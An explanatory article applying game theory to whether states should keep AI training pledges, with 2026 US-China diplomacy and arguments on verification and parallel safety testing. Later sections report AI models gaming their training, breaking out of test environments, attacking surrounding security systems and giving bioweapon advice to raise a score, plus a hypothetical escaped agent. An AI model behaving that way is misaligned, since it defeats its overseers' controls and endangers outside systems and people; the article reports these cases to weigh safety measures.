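# How much a complying state loses if its rival secretly breaks an AI pledge

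## What it means to be cheated on an AI pledge

An AI pledge is a promise by one government to another to limit its development or use of artificial intelligence, on the understanding that the other will do the same. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in 2026 to hold regular talks on the technology's risks, but so far they have promised each other little. Suppose they went further and each promised to halt the training of any model more capable than the best existing ones. (Training is the long computation, on many thousands of specialised chips, that produces a model.) One country stops a training run that is half finished. The other announces that it has stopped too, but secretly continues its own run in a hidden data centre, and the first country finds out a year later.

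The country that kept its word is worse off than if both had stopped. It is harder to say whether it is worse off than if it had cheated too, because both would then have spent the year racing, with whatever dangers that brings. Washington fears a hidden Chinese training run, and Beijing has the same reason to fear an American one.

### Four outcomes and three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to describe the problem. Each state either complies with the pledge or defects, which here usually means breaking it in secret while appearing to keep it. That makes four outcomes, and each has a value, or payoff, for a given state:

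- T, if it alone defects
- R, if both comply
- P, if both defect
- S, if it alone complies

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. The numbers below are invented and show only one state's payoffs, with higher being better. Formal models of an AI race are attempts to derive such numbers from assumptions about speed, risk and the size of the prize.

A government that sees advanced AI chiefly as a source of military and economic power would probably fill in the table for a training halt like this:

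| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | R = 7 | S = 0 |
| State defects | T = 10 | P = 3 |

This state gains 3 points by defecting, whether the rival complies (10 instead of 7) or defects (3 instead of 0). A rival with the same payoffs reasons the same way, so both defect and get 3 each, although both would have preferred the 7 they would get if both kept to the halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which requires T > R > P > S (here 10 > 7 > 3 > 0).

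Another government might worry more about the model itself, because it doubts that anyone could control the system at the end of the run. For that government a secret lead is a worse result than a mutual halt:

| Assurance game | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| State defects | T = 7 | P = 3 |

Now the state wants to comply if it is confident enough that the rival will. The political scientist Jervis (1978) explained this game in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with Rousseau's stag hunt. If the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag and all eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still leave his post because he suspects that another will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

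In the third game only one number changes, the payoff for complying alone:

| Complying is better either way | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | R = 10 | S = 5 |
| State defects | T = 7 | P = 3 |

A state might benefit from keeping a pledge to stop AI developers from releasing models that help users make biological weapons, even if its rival breaks the pledge. Its population would then face one source of danger instead of the two it would face if both states released such models. The state gains 3 points by complying if the rival complies and 2 if the rival defects, so it doesn't need to predict what the rival will do.

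### Two baselines for the loss

In each game the state that complies alone receives S. To say what it has lost, one has to subtract S from something, and there are two reasonable candidates. Exposure is P − S, the loss compared with having defected too. Betrayal loss is R − S, the loss compared with the outcome in which both comply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, exposure is 3 and betrayal loss is 7. Simple arithmetic connects them:

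R − S = (R − P) + (P − S)

The first bracket, here 4, is what a working agreement would have been worth to the state. The rival's cheating destroys that value whether or not the state keeps its own promise. Keeping the promise adds only the other 3 points to the state's loss.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the order in which two pledges seem dangerous:

| Pledge | R | P | S | Betrayal loss | Exposure |
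|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very valuable if it works, harmless to keep alone | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Modestly valuable if it works, dangerous to keep alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A state that keeps the first pledge while its rival cheats ends up exactly where it would have been if it had cheated too. It loses the benefit it hoped for, but its own compliance leaves it no worse off. Under the second pledge, most of the loss comes from the state's own compliance. Betrayal loss still ranks the first pledge as riskier, so a cautious government relying on that measure would reject the first pledge.

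Exposure helps a state decide whether to keep a promise that its rival may be breaking. A state that intends to comply can use betrayal loss to judge how much it would gain from making the rival comply too, and so how much to spend on inspectors or intelligence. A public that has just learned of a violation will probably measure its loss from R, since R is what its government promised. Betrayal loss is therefore a natural measure of public anger after a violation, but a poor guide to whether signing was a mistake.

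For a training halt, P is roughly the value a government places on the present situation, in which both countries train ever more capable models as fast as they can. A government that finds this race tolerable, perhaps because it expects to win, will set P high and conclude that it would lose a lot if its rival secretly broke the halt. One that thinks the race may end in disaster for everyone will set P low, and may find that it would lose very little by being cheated. Much of the disagreement about AI pledges is about P, even when it seems to be about how far to trust the other side.

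Jervis gives an example in a footnote of an analysis that left out one baseline. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off than at present. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building, but it did not consider the possibility that neither country would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In the terms used here, the army had estimated T, S and P but not R. It could work out Britain's exposure, but not whether a mutual promise not to build would have suited Britain better.

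### A test with three results

The test looks first at exposure, then at whether T exceeds R. It assumes R > P, since otherwise neither side would want the agreement. If exposure is zero or negative, the pledge is worth keeping whatever the rival does. If exposure is positive, the state is in a prisoner's dilemma when T > R and an assurance game when R > T.

In an assurance game one can calculate how much confidence the state needs. Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Complying then has the expected value pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting has pT + (1 − p)P. Complying is better when

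p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With the numbers above, exposure is 3 and R − T is 3, so the state should comply if it thinks the rival will more likely than not comply too. If S rises from 0 to 2, exposure falls to 1, and the state needs only a one-in-four chance that the rival will comply. Betrayal loss does not appear in the formula.

No such threshold exists in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting has the higher payoff at every value of p. Jervis notes that this holds if the two sides play only once. If they expect to play indefinitely, a state that cheats now puts later cooperation at risk, and he thinks the game can then be analysed much like the stag hunt. A training halt resembles a repeated game if the complying state can restart its own training once it discovers the violation and recover most of the lost ground. If the hidden run has already produced an irreversible lead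 by then, the halt was a single-play game.

The first branch of the test also needs a caveat, because a state can have S > P and T > R together, as it would if S in the first table rose from 0 to 5. Game theorists call this game Chicken. As Jervis describes it, a state that expects its rival to defect has to cooperate, because a total breakdown would be worse than exploitation. The state therefore has no reason to break its promise out of fear, but it is still tempted to, since it gains more by defecting against a complying rival than by complying too. A rival that understands this can also defect openly and rely on the state to go on complying. "Worth keeping regardless" strictly means that cheating in response to a cheat would leave the state no better off. The state has no reason at all to defect only if R > T as well.

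This analysis applies to each state separately. The United States and China have different positions in AI and may fear different things, so the same pledge could be an assurance game for one and a prisoner's dilemma for the other. Such a pledge is fragile even if the first state is sincere, because its rival would still gain by cheating.

### The cost of being exploited as something states can change

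Jervis's main contribution to the question was to treat S as a variable. He studied the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He held that the fear of being exploited drives this dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that the amount a state would lose by being exploited differs greatly between states and can rise or fall. At worst, the state loses its sovereignty. When the potential loss is small, a state can wait to see what the other does, and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on all sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it supervised its neighbours' internal affairs.

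The American argument over the hydrogen bomb, which Jervis also cites, is closer to the case of AI. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates believed that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two camps put very different values on S, so a treaty that the programme's opponents considered prudent would have looked suicidal to its advocates.

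Jervis's ideal is a state that would not suffer greatly if others cheated it, for example on an arms control agreement, but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Such a state has a small or negative exposure. He suggests several ways to get closer to this ideal. Inspection gives warning of a violation. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones limits what either side can lose at once. A state can also reduce how much its rival would lose by being exploited, which makes the rival less likely to defect out of fear. For this reason, some American defence analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. However, the state gives up some leverage by making its rival safer, and the rival may take advantage of that safety to commit hostile acts.

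Waiting to see what the other side does works only if the state can see it. In the opening case, the hidden run went on for a year. This detection lag, which partly determines S, is the time from the start of a violation until the other side knows of it and can respond.

A state can also reduce its exposure by being far ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, relied on this in a September 2026 essay that called for slower development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. If the United States slows by less than its lead and China does not slow, the United States still loses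 ground but stays in first place. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. From the policies she saw, she inferred that they considered a larger lead always better.

Jervis would have doubted this route for two reasons. He warned that a state that becomes safe by being stronger than others can also exploit them, and that they will arm in response. A wider American lead lowers American exposure but very likely raises China's. He also observed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Leaders who never feel that their lead is large enough will not accept a training pledge, however large the measured lead is.

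### What was on the table in December 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). The dialogue took shape during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. Both announced a channel between the governments for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage includes a limit on training.

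The two governments also did not settle what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet has no definition. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He also thought that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The risk is that a state that reports its own accidents to a rival that reports none reveals its weaknesses, though this is a far smaller loss than a year of training.

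*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 10 November, before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The presidents also reached an understanding there that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Like the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons,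 this understanding limits the use of AI but not its training.

Neither government was moving towards a training limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump at the summit opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In Hong Kong a few weeks later, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to the American executives' calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount". The Free Press Journal relayed his remarks from the South China Morning Post in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. It also said the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute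 for AI strategy and also spoke in Hong Kong, urged the two governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi were due to have their next chance to agree on these terms at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

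## The case for talking but signing nothing that binds

Sceptics of AI agreements expect that the United States would keep its promises and China would not, so they want Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but accept no binding limits. The view has support inside the American government. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Fox News that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that before President Xi's September visit, top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, and Trump's team disagreed on whether to negotiate at all.

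### Two ways to lose by keeping a treaty

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the simplest version of the argument in *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026, the week before Trump went to Beijing. The paper describes two ways a treaty can hurt the states that keep it. A party may leave openly and build whatever it wants after its former partners have spent years planning around the limits, as Japan did when it left the naval treaty system in the 1930s. Or a party may stay in the treaty and break it secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. R Street considers the secret breach worse because the complying states get no warning.

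R Street attributes both failures to the difficulty of verification and to how little a state loses by defecting. These causes explain the secret breach better than the open exit. Other navies knew that Japan was leaving, so better inspection would have helped them little. By R Street's own account, they suffered because they had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The equivalent after a training halt would be chips that companies never ordered and data centres that they never built. A complying state can therefore lose a great deal even if it learns of a defection at once.

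R Street argues that both causes are stronger in AI. The naval powers could at least limit tonnage, which anyone can measure and which roughly tracks a ship's strength. The closest equivalent in AI might be the number of parameters in a model, the values set during training, but R Street says this count reveals little about what the model can do. It also says that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

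Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this further in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. The same model, they point out, can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find nothing changed. They say that states compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is open to inspection or ceilings. (Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, as a note in it discloses.)

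The legal brief example is a good argument against pledges about how a state uses AI, but a weaker one against limits on training, which needs large numbers of specialised chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on those chips, including ones already in circulation. A government that could track chips well enough to deny them to China would also know something about how many China has. It still wouldn't know what the chips were computing, and its count would have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading sellers about the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Judging a training pledge requires an estimate of how much computing a state could hide, and R Street doesn't attempt one.

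### Why the sceptics expect China to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would want an agreement that it did not intend to keep. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Two years earlier, de la Bruyère and Picarsic had predicted in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that Beijing would also breach AI agreements and then demand new concessions in return for complying in future.

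The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a more conditional argument in May. McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy in President Biden's National Security Council, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He considers an effective safety agreement "unattainable" as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisal if it cheats. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks Beijing believes it can close the gap. A limit on training would freeze that gap or slow its closing, so China would be unlikely to accept one or keep to it.

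His main evidence is the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account and concludes that Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Sullivan's explanation makes Geneva weaker evidence of an intention to cheat, because officials who fear that an agreement would hold them back would behave the same way whether or not they would keep it.

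McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it then behaves well. It could wait for a frightening AI accident, since the first American-Soviet agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing came nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could close the loopholes in its export controls and widen its lead to 18 or 24 months, which McGuire favours. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If China fell far enough behind, he argues, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and would comply with the limits on its own, because it would expect superior American models to let the United States detect cheating and retaliate.

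McGuire's position differs from R Street's. He calls any agreement impossible to verify today but expects a larger American lead to make detection credible, so he sees the balance of power as part of the obstacle. His solution protects only one side. A China two years behind could do little to punish an American violation and would have to rely on American goodwill, yet McGuire advises the United States never to rely on China's. Jervis's warning about safety through superior strength applies directly.

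### After detection, what?

Even a state that catches its rival cheating may not be able to do much about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem when the United States was considering a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé wrote that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

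Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured government might have other policies it did not want to endanger. That left military measures, which he divided into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé doubted that these deter much, because the cheater either gets away with it or ends up no worse off than before: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

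The invented payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show when he is right. Suppose the victim detects a violation with probability q and then fully restores the situation without an agreement, so that the cheater gets P. Cheating has the expected value (1 − q)T + qP, and complying brings R. The cheater is therefore deterred only if

q > (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 10, R = 7 and P = 3, a 43 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because exposure would end an agreement that the cheater values. If the cheater places little value on the agreement and R is only 4, the required probability rises to 86 percent. Punishment that cuts the cheater's payoff from 3 to 0 lowers it to 60 percent. Iklé's pessimism thus applies most to a rival that cares little whether the agreement survives, which is how McGuire describes China.

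Punishing a violation also hurts the victim. Iklé wrote that a state has to be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence burden and the risk of a more intense military competition. Dodge and Hochberg's example of a failure of will is Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about but did not act on to enforce the treaty. After a broken training halt, a state might find the will to respond more easily, since many AI companies would be eager to start again. It could have more trouble finding the means, because restarting doesn't by itself recover a lost year. McGuire's own policy would also remove one possible punishment, since a government that has already cut China off from advanced chips can no longer threaten to do so.

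Roberts argues that Iklé meant his question as a practical problem, although opponents of arms control often quote it as if the answer were obviously "nothing". Iklé proposed a programme for solving the problem and later ran the American arms control agency. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and Roberts infers that the violations, some of them egregious, had not been bad enough overall to put presidents off. He also identifies a difficulty that Iklé missed, which is that allies often doubted American evidence of cheating. Some probably found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the cheater. An accusation about computations inside a closed data centre would invite the same response.

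### Beijing's reasons to distrust an American promise

The sceptics' argument also applies with the roles reversed. China could halt its training on the word of one American president, and the next could withdraw. Beijing would then face the open exit R Street describes.

Chinese writers have made parts of this case. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) traces how American AI policy changed from Trump's first term through Biden's to Trump's second, when it began to favour innovation and minimal regulation. Others complain that Washington says one thing and does another even within one presidency. At the end of Biden's term, China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* accused his administration of calling cooperation a pillar of its China policy while relying on competition and confrontation. A month after Trump and Xi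 agreed to hold talks on AI, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) said that American institutions, companies and politicians were putting up barriers to the talks.

Recent events give Beijing some grounds for distrust. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's AI dialogue with China, and that it showed little interest. Dodge and Hochberg note that the second Trump administration rescinded Biden's main rule on AI chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new rule further restricting China's access to chips took effect in November 2026, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Americans have a reason for distrust too, since the same article reports that China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised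 farm purchases.

If McGuire's figures are right, China could lose more from an American breach of a halt than America would from a Chinese one, because China would start from behind and have far less computing power to recover with. A cap set at the level of the best existing American models would reduce China's loss, because China could keep training until it reached the cap. American sceptics object to a cap for the same reason.

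The two sides also disagree about American law. Dodge and Hochberg assume that American companies would have to obey a treaty. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, posted in September that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own AI companies, according to the Associated Press. Both could be right, because courts can enforce a limit that Congress has written into law, but a president's promise to Xi would not by itself bind a private company, and a later president could drop it.

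Most Chinese specialists remain open to cooperation despite their distrust. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", but she supports reciprocal work on incident reporting and methods for testing models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends working in narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk. Their proposals are close to what R Street would allow.

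### What the sceptics accept and what they assume

R Street welcomes continuous dialogue, voluntary norms, crisis channels and efforts to reach a consensus on military AI. It values the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a way to communicate in a crisis. It says none of these measures would constrain American AI development, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September would not either. R Street worries that officials who want something to show for a summit may turn a conversation into binding commitments.

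McGuire also accepts dialogue if it deals only with safety, and he thinks stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons will eventually require cooperation. He approves of the 2024 statement that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but says it is probably "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the Shenzhen understanding as covering more than nuclear weapons but letting both armed forces keep adopting AI. Dodge and Hochberg concede much less, and regard multilateral AI governance as a diversion at best.

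R Street's line between voluntary and binding commitments is a poor guide to exposure. A state that voluntarily stops training while its rival continues loses as much ground as one that stops under a treaty, at least until it changes its mind. A binding promise can also cost little if the state would have done the same thing anyway. The general case against binding pledges therefore needs several factual premises, and they may hold for some pledges and fail for others:

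- A state can hide a violation that is large enough, for long enough, to gain a meaningful lead.
- The lead gives it real power over the complying state and does not leak away first.
- The complying state cannot recover the lost ground, or its government will not try.
- The cheater escapes most of the dangers that its own violation creates.
- The rival would rather have a secret lead than a working agreement.

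The sceptics also assume the present race is tolerable. R Street and Dodge and Hochberg compare a broken agreement with continued competition, in which the United States is ahead, and say little about what a working agreement would be worth. The British army made a similar omission over the railway to Seistan. Someone who thinks the race is worse than they do, and so sets P lower, could expect China to cheat and still favour signing.

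## The case for pledges a state would keep anyway

Some safety measures protect the country that takes them even if its rival takes none. A pledge limited to such measures requires little trust, so it appeals to people who doubt binding agreements. Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". He thinks enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. Talks would help both countries build safer systems and let each see what precautions the other was taking.

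*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, proposes an agenda for such talks. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither government would adopt precautions in exchange for the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander object to McGuire's hope that the talks will eventually constrain both countries' AI, because that would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation.

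### What testing costs and what it returns

Testing models for dangerous abilities is central to both proposals. Before a company releases a model, testers try to make it do things like design a new pathogen or evade its operator's control. If they succeed, the company can repair the model, restrict who uses it or withhold it. A government that requires such tests has to pay for staff and computing, and its companies lose time and sometimes a product.

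In return, the country can expect fewer accidents and less misuse. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says the British government's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing products and retraining some of its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of what happens without checks. Anthropic screens its training tasks because a model that can pass a task by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. For the experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons to get a better score. No other model that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to that degree.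 However, the misbehavior occurred only in simulations, and Anthropic was assessing the value of its own precautions.

A little algebra shows when a state gains by testing alone. Let *a* be the harm at home that its tests prevent, *k* their direct cost in staff, computing and lost sales, and *m* the ground the state loses to a rival that doesn't stop to test. Then

S − P = a − k − m

If *a* is greater than *k* + *m*, the state should test its models regardless of what its rival does. The formula leaves out the harm from the rival's untested models because the state suffers it either way. With invented values of 4 for *a* and 1 each for *k* and *m*, a state whose rival skips testing is 2 points better off if it tests than if it doesn't. If a state that skips its tests gains the same *m* over a rival that performs them, R − T also equals *a* − *k* − *m*, so the state has no temptation to cheat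 either.

The value of *a* may depend on what the rival does. Suppose the rival publishes an untested open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A terrorist who can use that model has less need for the one the complying state withheld. If the state's tests now prevent only 2 points of harm, it only breaks even. Tests that prevent accidents keep more of their value, because a system that escapes from an American laboratory can do damage in America regardless of what China has released.

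Sheehan reports that over the past four years China has introduced mandatory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation, which suggests that routine testing need not hold a state back much. But China's early rules were meant to control information online, and checking a chatbot for forbidden content is different from checking whether it can help design a pathogen. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt its review system to safety. Even so, China's experience is little evidence of how much a state would lose by withholding a leading model that fails its tests.

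### Warnings and stolen models

Incident warnings can also benefit the state that sends them. Suppose an American AI agent, a model that acts on computer systems by itself, escapes during a test and enters a Chinese bank's network. Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A prompt warning from Washington would make retaliation less likely, which helps the United States even if China never reports its own accidents.

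S is therefore likely to exceed P for accidents that cross the border or that the other government will notice anyway. It may not exceed P for an accident that stays inside one laboratory, where a warning reveals a failure and prevents no misunderstanding. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the September proposal as covering AI incidents that threaten national security. Those are roughly the incidents a state would benefit from reporting even if its rival did not, but much depends on how the governments interpret that category.

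A government that sends a warning gains nothing if nobody answers or believes it. A week after Bessent's November speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A dishonest government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning carries more weight if earlier ones proved true. This is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to develop the "habit of talking" that *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends they form before a crisis.

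The case for acting alone is strongest for securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. A state gains more from protecting its weights if its rival is trying to steal them, so it has more reason to comply when the rival acts in bad faith. Securing them can still take many staff away from other work. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

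China would have to give up more than the United States to keep this pledge, however. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open, because China wants other countries to build on them. If China promised to guard weights, it would have to give up part of that strategy, while the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed as well. If it does, both governments could promise to protect those models without having to change much.

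### What the 2026 pauses cost OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 both companies slowed parts of their work without getting a promise from their competitors. Several of the pauses followed incidents in which their models broke into outside systems during tests. Many affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe its summer pauses. A later one lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also called off the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed tests that included honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Its successor appeared in November,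 as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

| What the company held back | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month, from April | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: public release of its model Mythos | Nine weeks, until it released a version with safeguards | MacCarthy and Schonander |
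| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: a larger reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | ANI |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor nearly two months later | Bloomberg |

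OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored activity. That extra computing is still needed after a pause ends. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says its safety requirements slow its releases.

A lasting loss of position is harder to find. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is OpenAI's own claim about a single benchmark, and nobody knows how far ahead the company would have been without the delays. Still, such a result would be surprising if a few weeks' caution had left OpenAI unable to compete.

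The delays probably had some benefits too. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the pauses can explain only part of it.

The pauses also don't clearly show what a company loses by slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had become the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause in advanced training, weeks after OpenAI. Neither company stopped all its training, but both slowed down over the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have lost to a rival at full speed.

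Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them. The company withdrew that commitment in February because of what might happen if one developer paused and others did not. Its later pauses show that a company may find a short delay worthwhile without promising to wait as long as safety requires.

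### From companies to countries

A state has more to gain from testing than a company does, because a company bears only part of the damage its models do to strangers, while a government has to deal with all the damage inside its borders. This makes *a* larger for the state in the formula.

The ground lost, *m*, may be larger too. While OpenAI paused some of its training, other American developers could continue, so the United States lost less ground than OpenAI did. If Washington stopped every American developer, no domestic competitor could maintain the country's position. The country that gained would also be a military rival. A government may fear it could never recover from a Chinese lead, whereas OpenAI can survive losing customers to Anthropic.

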